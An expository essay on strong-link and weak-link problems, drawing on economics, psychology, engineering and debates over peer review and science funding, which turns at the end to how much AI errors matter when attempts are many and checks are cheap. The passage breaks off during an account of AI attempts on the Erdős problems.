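# Strong-Link and Weak-Link Problems in Science, and How Much AI Errors Matter

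## What makes a problem strong-link or weak-link

The outcome of a strong-link problem depends on the best result, so bad results do little harm, whereas the outcome of a weak-link problem depends on the worst result, so one failure can undo the rest. Writers have applied this distinction to sports teams, charitable giving, medicine and science. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can produce research results cheaply and in large numbers, and some of those results are wrong. A scientist can tolerate a system that usually fails if one excellent result makes up for ninety-nine bad ones, but the same system is useless or harmful if one bad result spoils ninety-nine good ones.

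In 2023, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni brought the two terms into the debate about how science should work, in an essay on his blog, Experimental History. His main weak-link example is food safety, because very safe food on one shelf does not make up for poison on the next. Regulators are therefore right to inspect factories, set minimum standards and ban what is dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, does not allow frozen asparagus if more than 10 per cent of the spears carry six or more beetle eggs or egg sacs. Such rules also stop Americans from trying casu marzu, a Sardinian cheese containing live maggots, which some people apparently love. A car engine is another weak-link case, because excellent spark plugs do not help a car with a broken transmission.

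Music is a strong-link problem. People listen to what they like and ignore the rest, so a terrible album harms almost nobody, although Mastroianni grants that bad music makes good music a little harder to find. Venture capital is similar, because an investor can lose money on most start-ups as long as one of them becomes worth a billion dollars. Inspectors would do harm in music, because if musicians needed a degree in musicology before they could release a song, listeners would lose some bad songs and most of the great ones. Mastroianni puts science in the same class as music, and he spends most of his essay attacking gatekeeping in research.

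### Where the terms come from

In a footnote, Mastroianni credits the terms to "this podcast discussing this book" but names neither. The description fits *My Little Hundred Million with Malcolm Gladwell* (Gladwell, 2016), a July 2016 episode of the podcast Revisionist History that discusses *The Numbers Game*, a book on soccer statistics by Chris Anderson and David Sally. This is a fairly safe inference, because Gladwell uses both terms and applies them to problems in general as well as to games. A reader who commented on a later repost of the essay at Experimental History also took Gladwell to be the source.

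Anderson and Sally concluded that a soccer team gains more from improving its worst player than its best. According to Tuck School of Business' *Book Seeks Truth Behind the Statistics in Soccer*, they used data from more than 8,000 matches in the top English, German, Spanish and Italian leagues between 2005 and 2011. Goals are rare in soccer and every player depends on the others, so the weakest player can waste eight good passes by botching the ninth. Basketball is probably the opposite, Sally told Gladwell, because a player like Michael Jordan could fetch the ball himself, dribble past several defenders and shoot. An amateur analyst later adapted the soccer method to ice hockey in *Strong and Weak Links* (2017) and found that the best player matters more in hockey.

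The definitions in the soccer book are looser than Mastroianni's because they describe only what usually happens. As *Strong and Weak Links* reports them, a strong-link game is one that the team with the best player usually wins, and a weak-link game is one that the team without the worst player usually wins. A better superstar can still help a soccer team; Sally found only that a better eleventh man helps more. A review on Football Economy notes that the data in the book's weakest-link chapter explain about a third of the variation, which is respectable for social science but leaves two thirds unexplained. Sally describes a continuum, with soccer towards the weak-link end and basketball towards the strong-link end.

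Gladwell carried the idea beyond sport. With $50 billion to improve American air travel, he would spend all of it on the bad airports around New York, because their delays spread across the whole country. He also called the Industrial Revolution a weak-link phenomenon, citing the economist Joel Mokyr's argument that it began in Britain because Britain had more skilled craftsmen and engineers than its rivals, people who could perfect an invention and make it useful. The episode's hero is Hank Rowan, an industrialist who gave $100 million to a nearly bankrupt public college in New Jersey rather than to MIT, where he had studied. Gladwell used the distinction to argue for spending on the weakest, and seven years later Mastroianni used it to argue that science should stop worrying about the weakest. Both uses are legitimate, but the distinction is useful only once somebody has shown which kind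 of problem is at hand.

### Four rules for combining results

Each of these examples has several separate results and a rule that combines them into one outcome. If the rule is the maximum, the outcome equals the best result and the problem is purely strong-link. If the rule is the minimum, the outcome equals the worst result and the problem is purely weak-link. If the rule is the average, every result counts equally. If the rule is the product, a single result near zero makes the outcome much smaller.

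Suppose five results score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The table shows the outcome under each rule, first for these scores, then with the worst score raised by 2, and then with the best score raised by 2 instead.

| Rule | 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | Worst score up by 2 | Best score up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Product | 2,160 | 4,320 | 2,640 |

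Raising the worst score from 2 to 4 is wasted effort if only the maximum counts, and so is raising the best from 9 to 11 if only the minimum counts. Either change raises the average by 0.4, so the best way to raise the average is to improve whichever result is easiest to improve. The first change doubles the product, while the second increases it by only 22 per cent.

Once the worst score reaches 4, it ties with the next lowest, and spending a third point on it would not raise the minimum, because the other score would still be 4. People who repair weak-link systems therefore have to keep shifting their effort to whichever part is now weakest.

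Multiplying the scores is the rule for a chain, meaning work whose result is right only if every step is right. If the scores are chances of success and the steps are independent, their product is the chance that every step succeeds. A chain therefore behaves much like a weak-link problem, except that improving a good step still helps. The economist Michael Kremer built his O-ring theory of production on this multiplication rule.

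### Why spread helps under one rule and hurts under the other

Two sets of results can have the same average but very different extremes. Each set in the next table adds up to 26, for an average of 5.2.

| Scores | Maximum | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 3,600 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 9 | 2 | 5.2 | 2,160 |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 11 | 11 | 1 | 5.2 | 770 |

When scores spread out around the same average, the best score rises and the worst falls. The overall result therefore improves if it is the maximum, worsens if it is the minimum, and stays the same if it is the average. It also worsens if it is the product, because for a given total the product is largest when all the scores are equal.

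The same holds for results that have yet to come in. Suppose a researcher makes n attempts, each equally likely to land anywhere between m − w and m + w, where m is the average and w measures the spread. On average, the best attempt will be m + w(n − 1)/(n + 1) and the worst will be m − w(n − 1)/(n + 1). With five attempts and an average of 5, a spread of 1 gives an expected best of 5.67 and an expected worst of 4.33, while a spread of 3 gives 7 and 3. Raising the number of attempts to twenty, with the spread still at 3, gives about 7.7 and 2.3. More attempts therefore have the same effect as more spread, which helps when the best result counts and hurts when the worst does. If there is no spread, the number of attempts makes no difference to either.

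A lower average can even be worth accepting if it comes with a larger spread. Suppose a careful source of results has an average of 5 and a spread of 1, while an erratic one has an average of 4 and a spread of 4. The best of five attempts has an expected score of 6.67 for the erratic source and 5.67 for the careful one. The worst of the five has an expected score of 1.33 for the erratic source and 4.33 for the careful one. The erratic source is therefore the better choice for a strong-link problem, but the worse choice for a weak-link problem.

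Mastroianni concludes in *The Death of Deviance*, a conversation with the podcast host Jim O'Shaughnessy, that the way to solve a strong-link problem is "by increasing variance, taking more weirder shots". He assumes that total failures are simply forgotten, as Newton's alchemy was. Using the maximum relies on the same assumption, since it counts only the best result. If a failed attempt does damage beyond the time and money spent on it, the outcome no longer depends only on the best result, and increasing variance has a downside.

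### Older statements in economics and psychology

Economists had described both rules forty years before Mastroianni's essay. A public good is something everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped provide it, and economists usually assumed that its amount is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, which tends to happen where each person has a veto on the total, for instance because each is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, which tends to happen where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might secure it.

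Hirshleifer was interested in free riding, the temptation to let others contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a person who gives less than everyone else lowers the total for himself too, and his neighbours cannot make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing and lose nothing. Hirshleifer therefore found that communities provide too little of a best-shot good, with a larger shortage than when contributions are simply added together, and that the shortage is much smaller for a weakest-link good. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the predictions.

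Hirshleifer also recognized that there are cases between the pure rules. In a short correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is one, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between. Cornes (2007) calls these cases "weaker link", and calls those between the sum and the maximum "better shot". Soccer is probably a weaker-link game, based on Sally's evidence.

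If the worst of the five scores gets a weight of 0.5, the next worst 0.2 and the other three 0.1 each, the weighted average is 3.8. Raising the worst score by two points brings the average to 4.8, while raising the best score by two points brings it only to 4.0. Both improvements help, but the first helps five times as much. Most real problems that people call weak-link are probably closer to this than to the pure minimum.

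In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. He illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on the combined work of all the builders, the sum of their work counts. If the wall varies in height, attackers will come over at the lowest point, so the minimum counts. If there are several walls, one behind the other, only the highest matters. In Varian's model, agents choose how much effort to make, given what it costs them. He shows that in the weakest-link case a system becomes less reliable as more agents join it because, as in the formula above, the worst agent in a larger group is likely to be more extreme. The effect disappears if all the agents are identical.

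In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a similar scheme, classifying group tasks by how members' work combines. In a disjunctive task, the group chooses one member's contribution, such as an answer to a mathematics problem, and can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed, so the group does only as well as its worst member. Steiner also described additive tasks, such as a tug of war, and compensatory tasks, in which the group averages its members' judgements. If several people guess an animal's weight, for example, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is better than most of the individual guesses.

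*Task performance*, a set of lecture notes on Steiner's scheme, adds that a group achieves the maximum in a disjunctive task only if it can recognise its best member. Suppose that the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 belong to five proposed answers. A group that can tell which answer is best gets 9, while a group that picks one at random gets 5.2 on average. Without a way to recognise good results, the outcome of a strong-link problem depends on the average, and spread no longer helps. The notes also suggest that a group can make a conjunctive task easier, if the work is divisible, by giving its weakest member the easiest part.

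### Series and parallel systems

Engineers use the same two rules when they connect components. A series system works only if every component works, while a parallel system needs just one working component. Suppose that each component works 90 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others. A series system of five components then works about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A parallel system of five fails only if all five components fail at once, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

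Redundancy turns a weak-link design into a strong-link one. An engineer who cannot make a part any better can install a second one beside it. If each of the five stages in the series system has two such components side by side, each stage works 99 per cent of the time and the whole system about 95 per cent, up from 59. The system still needs all five stages, but each stage now works if either of its components does. Whether a problem is strong-link or weak-link thus depends partly on design, and people can change it if they are willing to pay for the extra components.

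The gain from redundancy depends on failures being independent. If two pumps share a power cable, cutting it stops both, so the second pump adds no protection against a cut cable. Correlated errors, which several systems make on the same cases because they have something in common, weaken any defence that relies on redundancy.

Redundancy also protects only against the kind of failure the engineer planned for. For example, two valves might sit side by side, each controlling its own branch of a divided water pipe. If one jams shut, water still flows through the other, but if one jams open, nobody can stop the flow. The same pair is therefore a parallel system for someone who needs water and a series system for someone who needs to shut it off.

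### One activity can be both

Mastroianni's essay uses two patients to illustrate the same distinction as the valves. One needs a routine procedure, such as having a wart removed. An average doctor will do, and the patient mainly wants to avoid one who botches the job or prescribes a fake remedy. Medical degrees, licences and thorough checks on drugs serve this patient well. The other patient has a terminal disease. An average doctor is no help, because the average outcome is death. This patient needs something exceptional, and is furious at the authorities who ban an unproven drug and at the doctors who refuse to try a risky treatment.

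Both patients have the same doctors and drugs, but one has much more to lose from a bad result. A botched operation can ruin the life of someone who came in with a wart, while a useless drug leaves a dying patient little worse off than the disease would have anyway. One set of licensing rules has to cover both, and Mastroianni does not suggest that any version of them would suit everybody.

His other examples split in similar ways. A reader of the reposted essay at Experimental History objected that composing music may be a strong-link problem but reproducing it is a weak-link one, since a good receiver sounds no better than the bad speakers connected to it. Venture capital is a strong-link problem for an investor who holds shares in fifty companies, but hardly for the founder of one of the forty-nine that fail. Whether an activity is strong-link or weak-link therefore depends on whose outcome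 is at stake and which set of results determines that outcome.

Another reader, commenting on the original essay at Experimental History, made a more basic objection to Mastroianni's opening claim that there are two kinds of problems. The reader argued that some are "average level problems", where the value comes from raising the general quality, and that science is partly one of them. Great leaps in understanding may depend on the best work, but people also use science to answer many small empirical questions, and for that ordinary papers need to be reasonably good. The reader relies on research papers at work, and reported a similar complaint from a friend who is a doctor. The friend said the evidence for prescribing some very common drugs is still weak even after hundreds of papers and dozens of meta-studies, though the right research design could settle the matter.

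Mastroianni's strong-link and weak-link problems are the two ends of a range, and the older literature also covers cases between them. Economists treated the sum of everyone's contributions as the normal case and the two extremes as departures from it. Steiner's classification included tasks where the result depends on the sum or average of members' contributions, as well as tasks where it depends on the best or worst member.

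Another reason a practitioner's problem should depend on the average is that, when a question comes up, the practitioner usually has only a few studies to rely on. A brilliant paper on some other question does not help. Over a career of such questions, the quality of the answers will be about the average quality of the field. The outcome would depend on the maximum if the practitioner could look through all the results and recognise the best one, and on the minimum if every result had to hold at once.

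## The view that science advances by its best results

Mastroianni argues that in the long run, the best scientific work is more or less all that matters, and the bad work does not matter at all. He had made the same argument in an earlier essay attacking peer review, the practice of having other experts vet a paper before a journal publishes it. In a passage that New Savanna (2023) quotes, he complains that people who believe science is a weak-link problem are so keen to suppress false ideas that they do not mind losing a few good ones.

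### Dead theories, gatekeepers and replication surveys

Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem by pointing to the theories scientists have discarded. Nobody now believes in phlogiston, reads a person's character from the bumps on their head, or thinks that barnacles turn into geese. If ideas survived by luck, today's textbooks would hold a random mix of the cleverest and silliest ideas in history. He grants that bad theories can waste money and mislead people, sometimes for longer than a human lifetime, but he thinks theories that explain the world better tend to last.

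In *76. Adam Mastroianni*, an episode of the BJKS Podcast, Mastroianni proposes a test for whether someone sees science as a strong-link or a weak-link problem. Isaac Newton wrote down the laws of motion and a recipe for a precursor to the philosopher's stone. Mastroianni asks how many laws of motion you would give up to be rid of the recipe. He would give up none, and would happily put up with a thousand more alchemy papers. When he added that truth is more powerful than falsehood, the host, Benjamin Kuper-Smith, objected that this sounded like an assumption. Mastroianni answered that people can do things with true ideas. For example, bridges built on the right theory stay up more often than those built on the wrong one.

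That answer works well for bridges, but it is weaker for a field whose findings nobody uses to build anything, because a false theory can last for years without a practical failure exposing it. Kuper-Smith wondered whether his own doubts came from psychology, much of which has no obvious use. Mastroianni agreed, and said that most of today's psychology might be abandoned as alchemy was.

Mastroianni estimates that scientists collectively spend about 15,000 years every year reviewing papers to keep bad research out of print, and they spend a great deal more time on grant applications that mostly fail. Reviewers are also less likely to approve work that is novel, risky or interdisciplinary, so they turn away some of the best research along with the worst. Few people notice this loss because they never see the excellent studies that went unfunded, whereas terrible published studies annoy everyone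 who reads them. Mastroianni told Kuper-Smith that gatekeeping would make sense if the gatekeepers could see hundreds of years ahead, but even Newton could not have said which of his two projects would last.

His main evidence that gatekeepers block great work comes from Nobel laureates, whom he quotes at length in Experimental History. Peter Higgs said that no university would give him a job today, because he would not seem productive enough. Sydney Brenner said much the same of Frederick Sanger, who won two Nobel prizes but published little of importance between his work on insulin in 1952 and his first paper on RNA sequencing in 1967. These cases make it hard to believe that the present system never rejects a future laureate, but we can't tell from them how often it does, or how many hopeless projects the same committees stopped.

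Mastroianni also points out that the US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, after inflation, while science has become less disruptive. This is poor evidence against gatekeeping, since much else has changed since 1956. He acknowledged this problem in the earlier essay, where he called the historical record on peer review "all confounded".

Mastroianni also criticises replication surveys, in which researchers repeat a batch of published studies and count how many give the same result. He mocks the headline that "only 36% of them replicate", comparing it to picking novels at random in a bookshop and announcing that only 36 per cent are any good. He says that most studies do not matter, so it does not matter whether they replicate.

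He is right that little follows when an unimportant study fails, but the survey also bears on important ones. If about a third of the findings in a field hold up, readers have reason to doubt an exciting new result in it, and nobody can benefit from the best result without first knowing that it is true. A commenter at Experimental History added that many small results end up in textbooks. The comparison with novels is a good argument against choosing studies to repeat because they are convenient, but not against repeating studies that other people are about to build on.

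Mastroianni suggests that fear and concern about status lead scientists to behave as though science were a weak-link problem. One hostile member of a hiring or grant committee can ruin a career, so people stick to safe ideas. He also suspects that when scientists say somebody must stop bad research, they often mean that somebody must stop bad researchers from getting ahead.

### What a filter is worth when impact rises steeply

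In April 2023, Max Tabarrok turned the argument into a simple model in *a model of strong link science and peer review*. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) brought the model to a wider audience. In the model, each project has a quality (how good the laboratory work, theory or paper is) and an impact (how much it eventually matters). Most projects are of average quality and a few are outstanding.

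The two views differ over the shape of the curve relating a project's quality to its impact. On the weak-link view, the curve is a straight line or bulges upwards, so raising a poor project to average gains at least as much as raising an average project to excellent. On the strong-link view, the curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply, so a few top projects account for most of the total impact. Tabarrok then models peer review as a filter that perfectly removes the bottom half of projects by quality. The filter helps a lot in the weak-link case. In the strong-link case, he writes, "the average final impact barely changes", and the burden of reviewing may well outweigh the gain.

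An example shows that this is true of the total but not of the average. Suppose ten equally expensive projects have qualities from 1 to 10. Under a straight-line rule, impact equals quality. Under a steep rule, the worst project has an impact of 1 and each step up in quality doubles the impact, so the best has an impact of 512.

| Projects that get through | Straight line: total | Straight line: average | Steep: total | Steep: average |
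|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 55 | 5.5 | 1,023 | 102.3 |
| The best five | 40 | 8.0 | 992 | 198.4 |
| Qualities 5 to 9 only | 35 | 7.0 | 496 | 99.2 |

Under the steep rule, the five worst projects contribute only 31 of the 1,023 points, so removing them hardly changes the total. But removing them also halves the cost and nearly doubles the average impact of the projects that remain, whereas under the straight-line rule the average rises by less than half. A funder who can spend the savings on more projects like those that remain should therefore want a perfect filter *more* if science is a strong-link problem.

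The last row of the table, where reviewers remove the four worst projects and the single best one, is much better for Mastroianni's argument. Under the straight-line rule, the reviewers still do some good by raising the average from 5.5 to 7. Under the steep rule, they remove more than half of the total, and even the average is slightly lower than if they had let everything through. Tabarrok also says that his assumption of a perfect filter makes peer review look better than it is, and that reviewers who also cut some of the top projects could lower the average impact of research.

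A steep curve makes mistakes about the best papers very harmful, but the case against gatekeeping also depends on how often reviewers make them. Some forms of review may make few. One commenter at Experimental History agreed that science is a strong-link problem but defended double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, arguing that it lets through more of the good papers, though also more bad ones.

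### Whether major work needs minor work

Tabarrok's model assumes that each project's impact is independent of other projects, which may be wrong. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". Later writers named this view the Ortega hypothesis. It holds that great discoveries depend on much ordinary work, and that a science that kept only its best results would soon have nothing to build on. The rival view is named after Newton, who said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

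Researchers can test the two hypotheses with citations, because scientists are supposed to cite the earlier work they use. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews research on how science works, the Ortega hypothesis implies that highly cited papers draw on middling work as much as lesser papers do, while the Newton hypothesis implies that they draw more heavily on other highly cited papers.

The sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole tested this view on American university physicists in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They traced whose work the physicists cited and found that physicists who wrote highly cited papers mostly cited other highly cited authors. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest. Citations in sociology and criminology follow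 a similar pattern. For example, the reference lists of five of the most cited sociology articles include few average scholars.

The Spectator (1972) said that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea and that most scientists contribute nothing to progress. The Coles wrote only that their data allowed them to question the idea, and citation data can hardly support a stronger conclusion. A physicist may rely every day on a measuring technique, a table of constants or a repaired vacuum pump without citing whoever was responsible. Famous scientists are also cited for work that less famous people in their laboratories did. A commenter at Experimental History updated Ortega's case, arguing that science depends on an "ever rising floor of tooling" and that countries without that floor struggle to reproduce even decades-old results. If such a floor exists, citation counts would miss much of it.

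The Coles' data therefore support the claim that influence is very unequal, which is half of what Mastroianni needs. They are much weaker evidence that the rest of science could disappear without harm.

The same finding has also led people to opposite recommendations. The Coles' work led to calls for a smaller science, since most scientists seemed to add so little. Mastroianni wants a larger and looser one, and has invited anyone to do research and post it on the internet. Both sides assume that only the best work counts, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict who will produce it. If funders can, they should support those few people and save the money they spend on everyone else. Otherwise, any average scientist might produce the best work, so having fewer of them makes it less likely to happen. The sociologists Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin similarly proposed that scientific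 advance may owe a good deal to chance, an idea they called the Ecclesiastes hypothesis.

### Grants that forgive failure

If the best results matter most, funders should get more from scientists by letting them take risks. Comparing two American funders of biomedical research comes fairly close to testing this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of the life sciences, spends about $30 billion a year on biomedical research, according to Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso in *NIH Peer Review*. It reviews its grantees often, asks them to say in advance what they will deliver, and is unforgiving of failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses people instead of projects. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction.

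In *Incentives and Creativity*, the same three economists (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared about 70 investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used prizewinners because HHMI selects outstanding scientists, so a comparison with all NIH grantees would not show whether its support made a difference. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that a constant difference in talent between the groups would cancel out.

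The HHMI investigators published about 40 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also moved into new lines of research. They published about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Because their total output grew by a similar proportion, flops remained about the same share of their work, while the share of hits rose.

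This is the best evidence for the strong-link view in the debate about funding, because the extra hits came from scientists whose funder expected some of their ideas to fail. But Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure how far the model would scale, since HHMI supports a narrow elite. The economists could match scientists on their records but not on whatever promise the HHMI committee saw in them. An HHMI appointment also brings freedom, time and prestige together, so nobody can say which of these produced the hits.

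HHMI poses another difficulty for Mastroianni because it is extremely selective in choosing scientists, though generous once it has chosen them. Its success suggests that funders should stop reviewing good scientists every few years, but not that they can stop screening applicants.

### Whether reviewers can recognise the best proposals

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, and found that the grants reviewers had scored better led to more papers, citations and patents. A score that was worse by one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from the average) went with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations, 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications.

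Li and Agha found that reviewers' scores still predicted results when they compared applicants with similar publication records, past grants, institutions and career stages. This makes it less likely that reviewers were simply rewarding famous applicants, who would be cited whatever they did. The gap between better- and worse-scored applications was widest for high-impact publications, the ones that count in a strong-link problem. These findings would be hard to explain if reviewers were blind to quality or preferred dull work to good work.

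However, Li and Agha could follow only the grants that the NIH funded. Their data do not include brilliant proposals that reviewers hated and the NIH rejected, and rejecting such proposals is the kind of mistake Mastroianni worries about.

The scores also predict productivity much less well near the top. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 per cent. Within that group, the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive. This matters because, as they point out, the NIH often has money for only about a tenth of applications, so its committees spend much of their effort ranking proposals that are all good.

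Together, the two analyses suggest that reviewers can tell a good proposal from a weak one but can hardly tell the best from the merely good. In the table above, they could fairly safely remove projects 1 to 4 but would be close to guessing between 8, 9 and 10. That is a problem if impact doubles at each step. It is an argument for drawing lots among the good proposals, or for funding more of them, but it gives little support to abolishing review.

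### Wakefield and the two-problems reply

The most common objection to Mastroianni is that a single bad paper can do great harm. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his coauthors published a study of twelve children in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journalist Brian Deer later showed in *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (British Medical Journal, 2011) that the data were bogus, but by then the paper had started a worldwide scare. A commenter at Experimental History calls it one weak-link paper with catastrophic effects, and concludes that publishing science is mostly a weak-link problem even if funding it is a strong-link one.

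Wakefield's paper is awkward for both sides. It passed peer review at one of the world's leading medical journals, which counts against peer review, and Mastroianni does say that reviewers are bad at stopping bad research. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie also blames the publishing system, writing in *How Fraud and a Broken Publishing System Fueled the Vaccine-Autism Myth* that the journal took twelve years to retract the study. But the failure of peer review does not reduce the damage the paper did, and it may only mean that medicine needed a better check.

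The case is also not typical. Scientific American reported that news of scientific misconduct rarely spreads so widely, and that even Hwang Woo-suk's faked results on cloned human stem cells did not affect how doctors treated patients. Most bad papers probably do no more harm than wasting some time. In a weak-link problem, though, the rarity of disasters is only slightly reassuring.

A reply in the same discussion tries to defend the strong-link view by separating two problems. The writer says that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while making sure that everyone believes the right things is a weak-link problem. He would call the first "science" and the second perhaps "science communication". The writer is probably Mastroianni, because the next commenter addresses him as someone who became well known for an essay calling for the end of journals and peer review.

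The reply is fair as a matter of definition. Wakefield's paper did little lasting damage to immunologists' understanding of vaccines, but a great deal to what parents believed about them. These are different outcomes, and one can depend on the best result while the other depends on the worst.

But publishing a paper affects both. The commenter who answered compared the reply to the slogan that guns don't kill people, and added that dropping peer review would be a strong-link remedy for a weak-link problem. Other researchers read a paper in *The Lancet*, but newspapers will also repeat its findings with the journal's good name attached. Removing peer review for the sake of science would also remove it for everyone else who reads the paper.

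The reply holds up better where there is a separate check between a paper and the people it could hurt. A drug regulator, for instance, makes its own decision about what doctors may prescribe, whatever a journal has accepted, so researchers can publish freely while the regulator is strict. But no regulator stood between Wakefield's paper and worried parents who read about it in the newspaper. The two problems are separable in principle, but in practice only to the extent that someone has set up such a check. Mastroianni's promise that truth wins in the long run does not help here either, since children caught measles in the meantime.

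### Ordinary users and scarce money

The practitioner who called science partly an average-level problem raises a milder objection. Mastroianni could best answer that the current gatekeepers do not serve people who use research in their jobs either. The same practitioner complained on Experimental History that top journals reward a shiny new theory, when practitioners need more and better data.

That is a reason to change what the gatekeepers reward, but not to stop caring about ordinary studies. Mastroianni seems to accept this on particular questions. Another commenter reminded him that he had once called for large, high-quality studies of things like flossing and sunscreen. Nobody would answer such questions by running a hundred small, unusual studies and waiting for one to succeed. The commenter also mentioned taxonomy, the classification of species, where researchers still rely on a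 compendium dating back to Linnaeus in the eighteenth century and where made-up entries cause real trouble. Such fields look much less like strong-link problems than theoretical physics does.

The last objection is that research funds are limited. Unlike a bad album, which listeners can ignore, a bad research project uses up a grant, a laboratory and several years of somebody's salary. One reader of the original essay found it fascinating but missed any account of "how to allocate finite assets". This is a serious gap, because when funds are fixed, each failed project takes the place of another that might have succeeded, and bad work does harm even if everyone forgets it at once. Mastroianni can fairly reply that reviewing also costs a lot and that amateurs who work at their own expense take nothing from anyone, though amateurs cannot pay for a particle accelerator or a clinical trial.

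Readers' attention is scarce as well. Another commenter at Experimental History observed that a flood of low-quality papers makes the good ones harder to find, especially if nobody has a good way to measure quality. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) uses mathematical models to treat peer review as a way of shifting the burden of finding the best science among authors, reviewers and readers. If journals stop sorting papers, readers have to do it, and each may have to repeat work that two or three reviewers could have done once. AI systems that produce research cheaply would ease the shortage of money for many kinds of project but would leave readers with far more papers to sort.

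## The view that AI errors cost little when attempts are many and checks are cheap

A reliable check that takes little time or money would do this sorting before a paper reached any reader. If a computer can reject wrong results this way, even an AI system that gets 98 of every 100 attempts wrong could be well worth using.

The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics, where people have run AI systems on hundreds of open problems at a time. One correct proof settles a question no matter how many wrong proofs came before it. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They do not use Mastroianni's terms, but they are treating an open problem as a strong-link problem.

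### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent and n is 100, that chance is 87 per cent.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
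|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, a system with half the success rate per attempt needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same chance of at least one success. Returns also diminish as attempts increase. When p is 2 per cent, the first fifty attempts bring that chance to 64 per cent, and the next fifty add only 23 percentage points.

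The argument depends as much on cheap checks as on cheap attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs c to run and k to check, the average cost of a success is therefore (c + k)/p. When p is 2 per cent, that is fifty times the cost of one attempt and one check. An attempt that costs $5 and needs no human checking gives a success for about $250, but if an expert has to spend an hour checking every answer, the same success also takes fifty hours of expert time.

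### Many tries at one problem, or one try at many

The formula describes many tries at one problem, but most of the published figures come from one try at each of many problems. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a system tries 100 problems once each and solves two of them. Several different mixes of easy and hard problems could produce this 2 per cent success rate. The next table shows how many problems the system would solve on average in each case if it kept trying all of them.

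| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every problem | 2 | 18 | 87 |
| 10% on 20 problems, zero on the rest | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| 100% on 2 problems, zero on the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first round produces two solutions in all three cases, but further rounds solve most of the problems in the first case and no more in the third. Somebody who would be happy with a solution to any of the 100 problems already has two, and does not need to know which case applies. The difference matters to somebody who wants one particular problem solved, and they cannot find out which case applies from a single round.

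### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them on a website. He labels a problem "open" if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one, so the label is often wrong. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 helped locate published solutions to ten problems listed as open. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly through what it called a souped-up literature search.

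In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, to attempt all 700 problems that the site then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and used an AI verifier to select those that might be correct. Human mathematicians then graded the selected solutions.

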